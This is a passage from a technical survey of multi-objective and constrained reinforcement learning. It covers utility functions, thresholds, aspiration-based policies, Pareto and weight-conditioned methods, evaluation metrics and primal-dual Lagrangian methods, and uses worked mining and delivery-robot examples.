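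Separate values for each objective also make an agent's decisions easier to explain. If a robot trained on a single reward smashes a vase, it can report only that swerving would have lowered its value by, say, 3.451. With separate objectives, it can report that swerving would have saved the vase but made a collision with the family dog 0.5% more likely. The owner can then judge whether the robot overestimated the risk to the dog or gave it too much weight.

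Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to problems with a single reward. In their example, a mining company considers a risky exploration that could make it break its supply contracts. The company knows the contractual penalty but can only guess the damage to its reputation. The agent can learn a policy for each of several guesses, and the managers can choose after seeing what each policy does. This works well when there are few policies. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that the user needs help with a large set, for example from a model of the user's preferences built from pairwise comparisons.

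### Why the agent needs a record of its rewards

With a non-linear utility function, the best next action can depend on what the agent has already received. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) gives an example in which the first step gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability and leads to the same state. The agent then chooses between an action that gives (4, 0) and one that gives (0, 4), and the run ends. Utility is again the smaller of the two totals, and the criterion is ESR.

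An agent that remembers its first reward then picks the opposite reward and finishes every run with (4, 4), so it scores 4. An agent that sees only the current state picks the wrong action half the time, whether or not it chooses at random. Those runs end with (8, 0) or (0, 8), which is worth 0, so its average score is 2.

The Bellman equation fails here because the utility of a sum is not the sum of the utilities. The rewards (4, 0) and (0, 4) are each worth 0, but their sum, (4, 4), is worth 4. An augmented state, which combines the state of the environment with the discounted sum of rewards so far, solves this problem. As with the square-root reward for a cautious agent, the reward for each step can then be the increase in utility that it brings, and *AETDICE* (2026) uses this to turn ESR into an ordinary expected return. In the example, the first step earns 0 and the second earns 4 or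 0, depending on whether it supplies the reward that the first step lacked. If the utility is linear, the agent can ignore the running total.

The record is also unnecessary if the state already determines the accumulated reward, or if rewards arrive only on the last step. Under SER, randomness can replace the record. If the agent in the example tosses a coin for its second action, its average is (4, 4), which scores 4 without any memory. An SER agent may still need the record if its policy has to be deterministic.

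A commenter on an online essay by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert asked whether their method was simply single-objective learning with a more complicated objective. For a fixed, known utility function under ESR, that is essentially right, because the utility can be used as an ordinary reward. The commenter thought the real advantages of the multi-objective approach were that people can inspect the separate values and change the utility function while the agent is running. Neither is possible if the agent has learned only the combined number.

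Vamplew and Foale say earlier work had overlooked a practical drawback of augmented states. Unlike an ordinary agent, an agent with an augmented state still needs rewards after it has finished learning, because it uses them to update its running total. This is no problem in a video game or in online trading. But researchers who train robots to fold clothes or handle liquids may measure the reward with thermal cameras, motion-capture systems and accelerometers that a customer will not have. Even if the customer has them, these sensors can fail, and the agent then cannot follow its policy even though it still sees its surroundings.

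Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict the rewards and using its predictions after deployment. This should be easier than inferring rewards from human preferences, because the training data contain the true rewards. However, a prediction may not reveal what happened in a particular run. In the example, the model would predict the average reward of (2, 2) for the first step, whether the agent had received (4, 0) or (0, 4).

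Their second example shows that this can change which policy is best. The agent now has another option at the start, which always leads to a total of (3, 3). If it can see its rewards, it should take the uncertain route, because it can correct any imbalance and score 4. If it has only the predictions, that route scores 2 and the safe one scores 3. An agent trained on true rewards and then switched to predictions would still take the uncertain route. Vamplew and Foale therefore advise using the predicted rewards during training too, if the true ones will be missing later. The problem arises because both possible first rewards lead to the same state. If the two outcomes looked different, the model could distinguish them and the agent would do as well with predictions as with true rewards.

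### Priorities, thresholds and smooth trade-offs

Some users would rather rank their objectives than write down a formula. In a lexicographic ordering, the agent compares policies on the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties. If copper comes first, the agent chooses the copper site, and zinc matters only if two policies yield exactly the same amount of copper.

Thresholds make the ordering less rigid. In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) give every objective except the last a threshold above which more has no benefit. The agent caps each value at its threshold and then compares the capped values in order. With a threshold of 4 tonnes of copper, the copper site and the mixed site tie on copper, and the mixed site wins on zinc. So a threshold can select the mixed site, which no weights could, at least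 if the company has to choose a single site. If it may choose between sites at random and judges by averages, it can do better by going to the copper site 40% of the time and the zinc site 60%, for an average of (4, 6).

Users can also state how far the agent may fall short of the best possible result. Tercan and Prabhu contrast a threshold, "I need to get there in 30 minutes", with a slack, "at most 20% slower than the fastest I could". In the formal definition from *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the agent keeps only the policies that are within a set tolerance of the best on the first objective, then only those of the remaining policies that are within a tolerance of the best on the second, and so on. With a slack of 6 tonnes of copper, the mixed site is again kept after the first step and is the best of those left on the second objective.

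Both versions are hard to learn. A threshold applies to the whole run, while standard action values count only future rewards. An agent that already has 3 of its 4 tonnes may therefore try to collect 4 more when it needs only 1. Tercan and Prabhu found that adaptations of Q-learning also fail on a common kind of task, in which the first priority is to reach a goal and the others concern the route. If all the thresholds can be met at once, their order doesn't matter and the task becomes a constrained decision process. Otherwise, one can add the thresholds in order of importance until they can no longer all be met.

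A smooth concave utility avoids sharp cut-offs. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, transform the value x of each objective and add up the results:

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x > 0, and 1 − e^(−x) otherwise.

A gain of 3 counts for about 1.4 and a loss of 3 for about −19, so a good result on one objective rarely makes up for a bad one on another. The function also gives higher scores when gains are balanced, so the mixed site scores 3.2 and the copper site 2.4.

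Smith and colleagues compared this function with a threshold and a plain sum in BreakableBottles, a small simulated task. An agent has to deliver two bottles along a corridor of five tiles. It may carry both at once, but then it has a 10% chance of dropping a bottle on each tile, and a dropped bottle breaks. Its task reward is 25 for each delivery and −1 for each step, and a separate impact reward is −1 while a bottle lies on the ground. The researchers graded the agent on a score it was not given, which was the task reward minus 50 for each bottle left on the ground at the end. They trained the agents for 5,000 runs and repeated the experiment 100 times.

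| Method | BreakableBottles, while learning | BreakableBottles, after learning | Sokoban, after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth concave utility | 6.54 | 36 | 4.36 |
| Threshold on impact | 1.81 | 36 | 40 |
| Plain sum | 1.48 | 27.42 | −4 |

In BreakableBottles, the smooth function and the threshold led to the same final score, but the smooth function led to fewer mistakes during learning. Until the threshold agent can meet its impact threshold, task reward has almost no effect on its choices. Early in training, random exploration could leave it in a position where it estimated that every way of finishing was too risky, so it stalled. In some repetitions, its task reward stopped improving around run 2,000 and caught up only around run 4,000. The smooth agent always gave the task some weight. Smith and colleagues tested this explanation by rounding the impact values before applying the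 smooth function. Rounding to the nearest whole number lowered the score during learning from about 6.6 to 4.1, and rounding to the nearest hundred lowered it to 1.4.

In Sokoban, where the agent has to move a box without pushing it irreversibly into a corner, the threshold did far better. But when the researchers multiplied the impact reward by 10, the smooth agent also reached 40. The comparison therefore depends heavily on units, and the threshold had been tuned to the original units. In BreakableBottles, multiplying the impact reward by 100 lowered the smooth agent's score during learning to −3.49, below both other agents. A smooth function removes the need to choose a threshold, but the designer still has to choose the scales. In their essay, Smith and colleagues list this calibration as an unsolved problem, along with the risk that an agent with many objectives and a strong aversion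 to losses might never act.

### Meeting targets without maximising

An agent with a capped or smoothed objective still maximises it. Vamplew and colleagues (2024) propose a utility that falls once the agent has enough, such as minus the distance between its return and a target. This removes the incentive to gather ever more, but the agent still looks for the best way to hit the target. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, drop maximisation from the main goal. The user gives an aspiration set, a convex range of acceptable average totals, and any policy whose averages fall inside it is acceptable. The mining company might ask for an average of 4 to 5 tonnes of each mineral. A shopper might ask for ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, at no more than one euro each.

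The method first works out what is achievable. The feasible set F(s) contains every list of average future totals that some policy can reach from state s. At the end of a run it contains only zero, and earlier sets follow by working backwards:

F(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ f(s, a, s′) + F(s′) ], summed over the next states s′,

where f is the list of amounts that the step adds to the totals. F(s) then consists of all random mixtures of the sets F(s, a). The exact sets can have complicated shapes, so Dima and colleagues replace them with simpler ones inside them. With d measures, d + 1 reference policies are enough to span such a set. For the two minerals this is a triangle, and the three sites are its corners.

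In each state, the agent then picks a few candidate actions and gives each one a copy of its current aspiration, shifted and, if necessary, shrunk to fit inside what that action can achieve. It chooses the actions' probabilities so that the weighted average of the copies lies inside the current aspiration. After acting, it shifts and shrinks the copy for the action it took to fit the state it has reached.

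Suppose there is a single measure and the aspiration is an average total between 4 and 6. The agent first picks an action that can achieve only 7 to 9, so it gives that action the range 7 to 9. To compensate, it picks another action that can achieve 0 to 3 and gives it the range 1 to 3. If it takes each action half the time, the average lies between 4 and 6.

Every step preserves the average, so the final averages are certain to fall within the original aspiration if it was feasible at the start, the transition probabilities are correct, and the environment is finite and never returns to an earlier state. The guarantee does not cover individual runs. In the last example, every run may miss the range, just as tossing a coin to choose between the copper and zinc sites yields an average of 5 tonnes of each metal but never both on the same day. Dima and colleagues suggest favouring actions that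 reduce this variation.

The method lets the agent select one candidate action by any rule. The algorithm makes that action as likely as the aspiration permits, using the other candidates to balance it. The rule could favour actions with few side effects, or actions close to what people do in similar tasks. It could also avoid states from which the agent could make the future very unpredictable, in case it later malfunctions. Dima and colleagues advise against minimising any of these measures outright, since that would bring back the problems of maximisation. They would rather make safer actions more likely. They also see some value in randomness itself, because an action picked at random is unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

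A satisficing agent accepts any result above a minimum, so it is still free to maximise. An aspiration can also have an upper limit, and because the sets shrink along the way, even an agent that starts with only a minimum may later acquire an upper limit. This may not make an agent safer in practice, because the safety criteria are heuristics and the guarantee covers only what the user chose to measure.

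## How are policies learned for several objectives?

With fixed weights on the objectives, any ordinary algorithm can find a policy, but starting again for each new choice of weights is inefficient. Most multi-objective algorithms therefore try to reuse what the agent learned under one set of weights when training it under another. Others don't use weights.

### One policy for each choice of weights

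The simplest method is to train a policy, measure its average return on each objective, and repeat with different weights. To avoid wasted training, optimistic linear support picks the weights where a new policy could most improve on the best one found so far. Suppose the mining company first trains with all the weight on copper and then with all the weight on zinc, and gets policies with average returns of (10, 0) and (0, 10). The company knows only that no policy averages more than 10 tonnes of either mineral, so an undiscovered policy might score as much as 10 at any weights. The better of the two known scores is lowest when each mineral has a weight of 0.5, where both policies score 5. The possible gain is therefore largest there, and the algorithm trains with those weights next.

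If the company finds nothing better than 5, it already has a convex coverage set. If it finds a new site that yields (7, 7), it next tries w = 0.3 and w = 0.7, where the new site ties with one of the old ones. The company now knows that no policy averages more than 14 tonnes in total. At w = 0.7, the best policy that could still exist would therefore yield (10, 4), which scores 8.2, compared with 7 for the best found so far. The company can stop once the largest possible gain is too small to matter.

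The agent can also use old policies to choose actions under new weights. In generalised policy improvement, it looks up the action values of every stored policy, applies the new weights, and takes the action with the highest result. If the stored values are accurate, the resulting policy performs at least as well under those weights as every stored policy, without further training. GPI-LS, a baseline in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), combines this rule with a method for choosing which weights to train on next.

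However, the number of possible weight combinations grows quickly with the number of objectives. In steps of 0.1, there are 11 combinations for two objectives, 66 for three and 3,003 for six.

### One network for all weights

A weight-conditioned policy is a single network that takes the objective weights as an extra input, so the user can change its behaviour without retraining it. During training, the agent typically draws new random weights for each run. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) uses an actor-critic version called MOPPO, which extends the widely used PPO algorithm. MOPPO's critic predicts a separate value for each objective, and the actor's update combines these values using the weights.

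Yang, Sun and Narasimhan introduced a version of Q-learning for this setting in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (2019). The network's output Q(s, a, w) is a list of expected returns, one per objective, for an agent that takes action a in state s and then acts according to weights w. The envelope update is

Q(s, a, w) ← r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Q(s′, a\*, w\*),

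where a\* and w\* are the action and weights that maximise w · Q(s′, a′, w′) over all actions a′ and all weights w′. The dot stands for the weighted sum.

An ordinary update searches only over actions and keeps w′ equal to w. Suppose the current weights are 0.9 for copper and 0.1 for zinc, and the best plan the network has found under them is the mixed site, worth 4. The network has already found the copper site under weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and that site is worth 9 under the current weights. The envelope update uses this discovery immediately, whereas the ordinary update ignores it. Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, note that the method provably converges when the agent stores its values in a table. There is no such guarantee with a neural network.

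### Sets of values instead of weights

Pareto Q-learning stores a set of value vectors for each state and action. To update a set, the agent collects the vectors for all actions in the next state, discards the dominated ones, discounts the rest and adds the latest reward. Suppose the mining company plans for two days without discounting. It can reach six totals and keeps five: (20, 0), (14, 4), (10, 10), (4, 14) and (0, 20). It discards (8, 8), the total for two days at the mixed site, because a day at each of the other sites yields (10, 10). If the company plans for three days, the set grows to seven totals.

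These sets contain solutions that no weights would select, such as (14, 4), but they grow much faster when transitions are random. If an action can lead to either of two states and each state has five vectors, the agent has to consider 25 combinations, because it can pair any plan in one state with any plan in the other.

Pareto Conditioned Networks avoid storing the sets. The network takes a desired return for each objective as input and learns from past runs which actions led to those returns. This works best in deterministic environments, because in stochastic ones a bad action can lead to a high return by chance.

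### Combining gradients

Policy gradient methods can also work without fixed weights. Each objective has its own gradient, and following the sum of the gradients may improve one objective but worsen another. Suppose the policy has two parameters, the copper gradient is (1, 0) and the zinc gradient is (−2, 1). Their sum is (−1, 1), and a small step in that direction raises zinc at a rate of 3 but lowers copper at a rate of 1.

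Multi-gradient descent instead follows the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the gradients. Here that is 0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (−2, 1) = (0.1, 0.3), which raises both minerals at a rate of 0.1. A small enough step along this vector improves every objective unless the vector is zero. If it is zero, the policy is Pareto-stationary, meaning that no small change improves all the objectives. The policy may still be far from the Pareto front, since a larger change could improve everything. The user also cannot choose which trade-off the method reaches, because the gradients determine the weights.

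### Non-linear utility, one run at a time

Under ESR, where the utility function applies to each run separately, an agent generally needs an augmented state. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) gives an algorithm for this case with a guarantee on how close it comes to the optimum. In the paper's introductory example, a taxi in neighbourhood A has three time steps left. It can serve three rides in A, one in A and one in B, or two in B, for totals of (3, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2). If the utility is the square root of the product of the two totals, only the plan with one ride in each neighbourhood scores above 0.

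The algorithm extends the Bellman equation to three inputs: the state s, the rewards R accumulated so far, and the number of steps t that remain out of T:

V(s, R, 0) = u(R)

V(s, R, t) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′, R + γ^(T−t) r(s, a), t − 1)

The algorithm applies the utility u only at the end of the run and works backwards from there. After one ride in A, the taxi has R = (1, 0) and two steps left. It can finish with (1, 1) and a utility of 1 if it drives to B, but staying in A gives a utility of 0. With only one step left, driving to B would be pointless, so the policy must also depend on time.

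R could take a huge number of values, so the algorithm rounds each entry down to a multiple of a small number α. This loses at most α per objective and step, or αTd in total with d objectives. If δ is the largest change in total reward that keeps the change in utility below a tolerance ε, then setting α = δ/(Td) keeps the policy within about ε of the optimum. The computing time is proportional to

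|S|² |A| (T/α)^d,

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. This avoids a search through all possible histories, but the time is still exponential in the number of objectives. For a utility that adds up ln(x + 1) over the objectives, Peng and colleagues use δ = ε/d. With two objectives, 100 steps and a tolerance of 0.1, (T/α)^d is then 160 billion. With α = 1 it would be 10,000, but with five objectives even α = 1 makes it 10 billion.

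Peng and colleagues used α = 1 in their experiments, which is too coarse for the guarantee to be useful. A simulated taxi served between two and five groups of passengers on a 15 × 15 grid. With five groups and the geometric mean as utility, the algorithm scored 2.31, compared with 1.18 for a Q-learning method that also keeps track of past rewards and 0 for an equally weighted sum. The algorithm did worse when the utility was the smallest of the groups' totals. With two groups, it scored 3.00, while switching at fixed times between the best policy for each group scored 4.07. An optimal policy could not have scored lower than this switching policy, so the approximation reduced the algorithm's score.

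The algorithm must be given the transition probabilities and assumes that the reward for each state and action is fixed. A second algorithm learns the probabilities, but Peng and colleagues tested only the first, in deterministic environments.

Under SER, where utility applies to the average over runs, the right action after one chance event can depend on what the policy does after other possible events. An agent that learns state by state does not take this into account. *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (2022) tested a form of Q-learning that tracks the expected reward accumulated so far. The task was Space Traders, a small simulation in which a ship flies out and back by routes that differ in speed and risk. The agent's choice of best policy kept changing during training, and the 20 runs did not all end with the same policy.

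### How to score a set of policies

The most common score is hypervolume, which in two dimensions is the area that a set of policies dominates above some reference point. Suppose the company has three policies worth (8, 2), (5, 5) and (2, 8), and the reference point is (0, 0). Each policy dominates a rectangle, and dividing the union of the three rectangles into vertical strips gives an area of 2 × 8 + 3 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 37. The area without the middle policy is 28, so that policy adds 9, or 24% of the total. Moving the reference point to (−10, −10) raises the total to 297, and the same 9 is then only 3%. Results therefore depend on the researcher's choice of reference point, and also on the units.

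Expected utility is the score of the best policy in the set for each choice of weights, averaged over randomly drawn weights. For these three policies it is 6.5. Removing the middle one doesn't change this value, because one of the other two always does at least as well under a weighted sum. Some researchers instead average the score of the policy the agent follows under each choice of weights. A third measure, sparsity, is based on the squared gaps between neighbouring solutions, and lower is better.

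Results with similar hypervolumes can also differ in sparsity. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports nine results for a simulated walking robot. Six have hypervolumes between 4.98 and 5.15 (in units of 10,000), but their sparsities range from 0.09 to 1.94.

The same few test environments recur throughout the field, many of them from a software collection called MO-Gymnasium:

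| Environment | Task | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | Steer a submarine to one of ten treasures | Treasure value and time |
| Fruit Tree | Go left or right down a branching tree to a fruit | Six nutrients |
| Resource Gathering | Bring home gold or a gem past two enemies | Gold, gem and survival |
| MuJoCo robots | Make a simulated robot run or hop | Speed, energy use and others, up to five |

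### Sharing experience across weights

Weight-conditioned networks still learn mainly from the weighted rewards used in training. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hung and colleagues, 2026) separates knowledge of the environment from knowledge of the reward. Its method, MORL-FB, learns an occupancy measure for each starting state-action pair and uses it to compute the action value for any reward.

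Two networks, F and B, represent these visits in compressed form. The visits to (s′, a′) from (s, a) are roughly F(s, a, z) · B(s′, a′), where z is a list of numbers that encodes the reward. To compute z, the agent averages the product of B and the weighted reward over many past steps. The action value is F(s, a, z) · z, so the agent only has to recompute z when the weights change.

An earlier reward-free method drew z at random during training, which worked badly here because most random values correspond to rewards that no user would choose. MORL-FB instead computes z from random weights and a sample of past steps. Different samples give slightly different values of z, so the agent also practises on related rewards. Without this step, MORL-FB's average utility on a four-legged robot fell from 3,930 to 1,450.

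Chen and colleagues tested MORL-FB on six robot tasks with two to five objectives, using 3 million steps and five repetitions. They compared it with PD-MORL, a weight-conditioned method that had three to five times as much data. MORL-FB had the higher average utility on five tasks, including 813 against 293 on a humanoid with two objectives. But on a two-legged walker, MORL-FB was only slightly ahead on utility and had a lower hypervolume (4.3 against 5.5, in units of 10 million), and PD-MORL did at least as well in 56% of direct comparisons.

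MORL-FB's advantage was clearer when the agents trained on only a few sets of weights, which either put all the weight on one objective or weighted every objective equally. PD-MORL, without its extra data, and another leading method both got noticeably worse, while MORL-FB barely changed. The two weaker methods had done well on two-objective tasks but fell behind on some tasks with three or five objectives. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that MORL-FB needs better exploration where rewards are rare.

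Sharing can also do harm if different weights require very different behaviour. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (Zhang, Xiong and Zhang, 2026) therefore trains a handful of policies. For each run, the algorithm estimates the score each policy would get under the current weights and assigns the run to the policy with the highest estimate. It then updates each policy using only the runs assigned to it.

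A conflict coefficient measures how much the occupancy measure of each underlying policy differs from the average of them all. For two policies, it is 0 if they visit the same states and actions equally often and 1 if they have none in common. In a test where two goals were moved apart, the coefficient rose from 0 to 0.74 and then 1, while the reward that routing saved during learning rose from 0 to 5.8 and then 36. Routing is therefore most useful when the objectives lead the agent to different places.

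On ten robot-arm tasks, routing succeeded 85.6% of the time, compared with 82.0% for the best existing method and 81.3% for assigning runs to policies at random. In Deep Sea Treasure, routing found ten different trade-offs, while Pareto Q-learning found about eight and envelope Q-learning found one. On three simulated robots, routing's hypervolume was 7% to 14% higher than that of the strongest method in the main comparison, but on two of them the differences were small relative to the variation between repetitions.

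### Learning the objectives from comparisons

All these methods need a reward for each objective. Mu and colleagues learn these rewards from a teacher, who sees two short stretches of behaviour and a set of weights, and says which stretch is better under those weights. A network predicts a reward vector for each step. The more one stretch's weighted total exceeds the other's, the higher the predicted probability that the teacher prefers it. Training adjusts the network to match these predicted preferences to the teacher's answers, and envelope Q-learning then uses the predicted rewards.

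The teacher in their experiments was a program that computed its answers from the true rewards. In each round, it judged 300 pairs under each of 10 weights, giving 3,000 answers. A person would find this exhausting and might not know what a weight of 0.7 on safety means.

Mu and colleagues compared the result with envelope Q-learning on the true rewards. The two had similar expected utility in Deep Sea Treasure and Fruit Tree, but the learned rewards gave a lower hypervolume in Resource Gathering. On a simulated motorway, the learned rewards did better on both measures. The teacher's answers contain no information beyond the true rewards, so the learned rewards must have done better there because they were easier to learn from. Mu and colleagues suggest that the agent trained on the true rewards focused too much on speed at first and had to relearn after collisions.

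They also prove that a perfect teacher, able to compare any two stretches under any weights, is enough to find the whole Pareto front. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) proves that, in its own setting, learning from preferences always recovers the policies that are best under equal weights. With two objectives, every policy it recovers is approximately Pareto-optimal. With three, whether this holds depends on how far the weights are from equal. The recovered policies don't cover the whole front in either case.

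### Do agents follow the weights?

A method can reach a high hypervolume even if more weight on copper does not bring more copper. De las Heras Molins and colleagues tested the effect of the weights in three games: Tetris, Snake and a team battle game. They compared the weight-conditioned MOPPO with an ordinary PPO agent and with a version of MOPPO that was not given the weights. For each game they trained 30 agents of each kind and picked the best by game performance and by return under equal weights. They then ran the weight-conditioned agent with 30 evenly spaced weight settings.

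For each objective, they computed the rank correlation between its weight and its return. The correlation is 1 if the return always rises with the weight, −1 if it always falls as the weight rises, and 0 if it has no overall tendency to do either.

| Game | Hypervolume, ordinary agent | Hypervolume, weight-conditioned agent | Rank correlation for each objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.87, 0.73, 0.70 |
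| Snake | 1.17 | 1.02 | 0.96, −0.16, −0.66 |
| Team battle | 1.33 | 0.37 | 0.74, 0.52, 0.06 |

The ordinary agent ignored the weights, yet it had the higher hypervolume and expected utility in two of the three games. Its hypervolume was higher because it played well enough to dominate a large area with almost a single behaviour. The weight-conditioned agent responded well to the weights in Tetris, where it soon began to rotate pieces more often after the weights changed in the middle of a game. In Snake, however, it earned less from eating the remains of dead snakes when that objective had more weight.

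Even an optimal agent may show a low or negative correlation. With three objectives, raising one weight also changes the other two, and the agent may then switch to a policy that does worse on the objective whose weight was raised. De las Heras Molins and colleagues also mention badly designed rewards as a possible cause.

The problem matters more as researchers apply these methods to robots. *PROMO* (2026) trains a weight-conditioned policy for four-legged robots and examines whether learning a broad Pareto set makes the weights useful as controls. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026) trains a humanoid in a similar way and reports hypervolume and expected utility.

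Rank correlation can also mislead, because it doesn't measure how finely the weights control the agent's behaviour. If the mining company has only the copper and zinc sites, an optimal agent goes to the copper site whenever copper's weight is above 0.5 and to the zinc site whenever it is below. Over evenly spaced weights, the rank correlation is about 0.87, as high as the best result in Tetris, but the user can choose between only two behaviours, however finely they adjust the weights.

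## How can an agent maximise reward while keeping a cost below a limit?

Choosing weights for the objectives does not fix how much of each one the user gets. Sometimes the user can state an acceptable amount directly, such as a maximum number of falls. A constrained Markov decision process has a reward to maximise and one or more costs, each with a limit on its expected total. Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* is the standard reference. With a single cost, the problem is to

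maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where J_r(π) is the expected return of policy π, J_c(π) is its expected total cost, and d is the limit.

Suppose a delivery robot chooses between two routes. The fast route earns a reward of 10 but causes one noise complaint, and the slow route earns 4 and causes none. The city allows an average of at most 0.3 complaints per trip. If the robot takes the fast route with probability p, its expected reward is 4 + 6p and its expected cost is p. The best policy therefore takes the fast route 30% of the time and earns an average of 5.8 per trip. Of the two policies that always take the same route, only the slow one meets the limit, and it earns 4.

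For longer problems, one can find the best policy with a linear programme over the occupancy measure μ:

maximise Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to Σ μ(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ d,

Σ μ(s, a) over a = ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) μ(s′, a′) for every state s,

and μ(s, a) ≥ 0.

c(s, a) is the cost of taking action a in state s, and ρ(s) is the probability of starting in s. The conditions on the last two lines define the polytope of possible occupancy measures. The cost limit cuts through this polytope and creates new corners, where the policy is random. The number of positive entries at an optimal corner is at most the number of states plus the number of limits. Every state the policy visits has at least one positive entry, so with a single limit the policy needs to randomise in at most one state.

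### Putting a price on cost

No fixed penalty for complaints singles out the right policy. If a designer subtracts a penalty λ from the reward for each complaint, the fast route is worth 10 − λ and the slow route 4. A robot trained on this reward always takes the fast route if λ is below 6. If λ is above 6, it always takes the slow route and gives up reward it could have earned within the city's limit. At exactly 6 the routes tie, so taking the fast route 30% of the time is no better than any other mixture.

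The penalty is still useful for solving the constrained problem. The Lagrangian combines the reward and the limit:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ [J_c(π) − d], with λ ≥ 0.

The Lagrange multiplier λ sets how much each unit of cost lowers L. Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then picks a non-negative λ to make L as low as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive and the opponent can make L arbitrarily low by increasing λ. If the policy stays within the limit, the opponent's best choice is λ = 0, which leaves J_r(π). Maximising L against this opponent is therefore the same as solving the constrained problem.

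The dual problem reverses the order, so that the opponent has to pick λ first. Moving second is an advantage, so the value of the dual problem is never below the constrained optimum. For the robot,

L = 4 + 0.3λ + (6 − λ)p.

The highest value over p is 10 − 0.7λ if λ is below 6, and 4 + 0.3λ if it is above. The opponent's best choice is λ = 6, where both expressions equal 5.8, the same reward the best constrained policy earns.

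Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the constrained problem and its Lagrangian dual have the same optimal value if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy meets every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition). Expected return is not a concave function of the policy, so the proof uses occupancy measures instead. If we average the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different limits, some policy has that average as its occupancy measure, and its reward and cost are the averages of theirs. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the limit, which together with Slater's condition makes the two optimal values equal.

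For the robot, that function is 4 + 6d, and its slope of 6 is the optimal multiplier. The multiplier thus measures how much reward the robot could gain per unit increase in the limit. Raising the limit from 0.3 to 0.4 complaints per trip would add 0.6 to the reward.

Neural networks cannot represent every policy exactly. Paternain and colleagues show that if a network can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε in every state, the error in the occupancy measure is at most ε/(1 − γ). The duality gap is therefore small if ε is small enough, although the bound on the occupancy error is 100ε when γ = 0.99. A gap can also arise when the transition probabilities are uncertain and the cost limit must hold in the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which one probability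 can take any value in a range, and the gap disappears if the range shrinks to a single value.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that, even with a zero gap, finding the right multiplier and then running an ordinary learning algorithm may not produce the right policy. With λ = 6, the algorithm may return any mixture of the two routes, including one that breaks the limit. The paper adds the multiplier to the state so that the trained policy can keep responding as the multiplier changes.

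### Learning the price

Primal-dual algorithms learn the policy and the multiplier together:

1. Start with any policy and a multiplier, often λ = 0.
2. Run the policy and estimate its expected cost.
3. Improve the policy slightly, using r − λc as the reward.
4. Change λ to λ + η [J_c(π) − d], or to 0 if that is negative, where η is a step size.
5. Go back to step 2.

An agent can subtract the cost from its reward after weighting the cost by a multiplier, which rises while the cost is over the limit and falls while it is under. Safe RLHF, a method for training language models, adjusts a multiplier in the same way.

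Slater's condition puts an upper bound on the optimal multiplier λ. At that λ, no policy has a Lagrangian above 5.8. Always taking the slow route gives a Lagrangian of 4 + 0.3λ, so the optimal λ is at most 6. Algorithms often cap the multiplier at a bound like this, which is higher when the safest policy's cost is closer to the limit.

However, the price λ keeps overshooting. Suppose the robot adapts fully to the current λ in every round, η is 1, and λ starts at 5.75. The robot takes the fast route, which raises λ by 0.7 to 6.45. It then takes the slow route for two rounds while λ falls to 5.85, and switches back to the fast route. After ten rounds λ is 5.75 again and the cycle repeats. The robot has taken the fast route three times and the slow route seven times, averaging exactly 0.3 complaints and a reward of 5.8. But none of the ten policies is the right one. If training stops on a fast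 round, the city gets a robot that causes more than three times the permitted number of complaints.

Changing the policy more gradually does not solve this. If the robot takes the fast route too often, the penalty climbs above 6. The penalty is still above 6 when the robot gets back to 30%, so the robot keeps cutting its use of the fast route below that level. The penalty then falls too late as well.

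The usual guarantees for primal-dual algorithms therefore apply to a mixture of all the policies from training. In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object that the user has to store every policy and pick one at random for each run. The cost stays below the limit only on average over this choice, and any single policy may far exceed it. If the states are few enough to list, one can instead average the policies' occupancy measures and extract a single policy from the result, as Li and colleagues do. For the robot, this gives the right answer of 30%. Averaging neural network weights has no such guarantee.

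### Making the last policy reliable

Last-iterate results guarantee that the final policy itself is nearly optimal and nearly within the limit. Most of them rely on regularisation. The algorithm adds a bonus for randomness to the reward, equal to τ times the entropy of the policy's action probabilities. For any price, the best policy for the robot then satisfies

p / (1 − p) = exp[(6 − λ)/τ].

With τ = 0.1, a Lagrange multiplier of 6.085 makes 30% the unique best choice. The policy now changes smoothly with the multiplier instead of jumping from one route to the other.

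Many algorithms also pull the multiplier λ slightly towards zero at each step, with a strength set by τ. This damps the oscillation, but once λ settles, the cost exceeds the limit by τλ. With τ = 0.01, the robot ends up taking the fast route 36% of the time. A smaller τ reduces the excess but slows learning.

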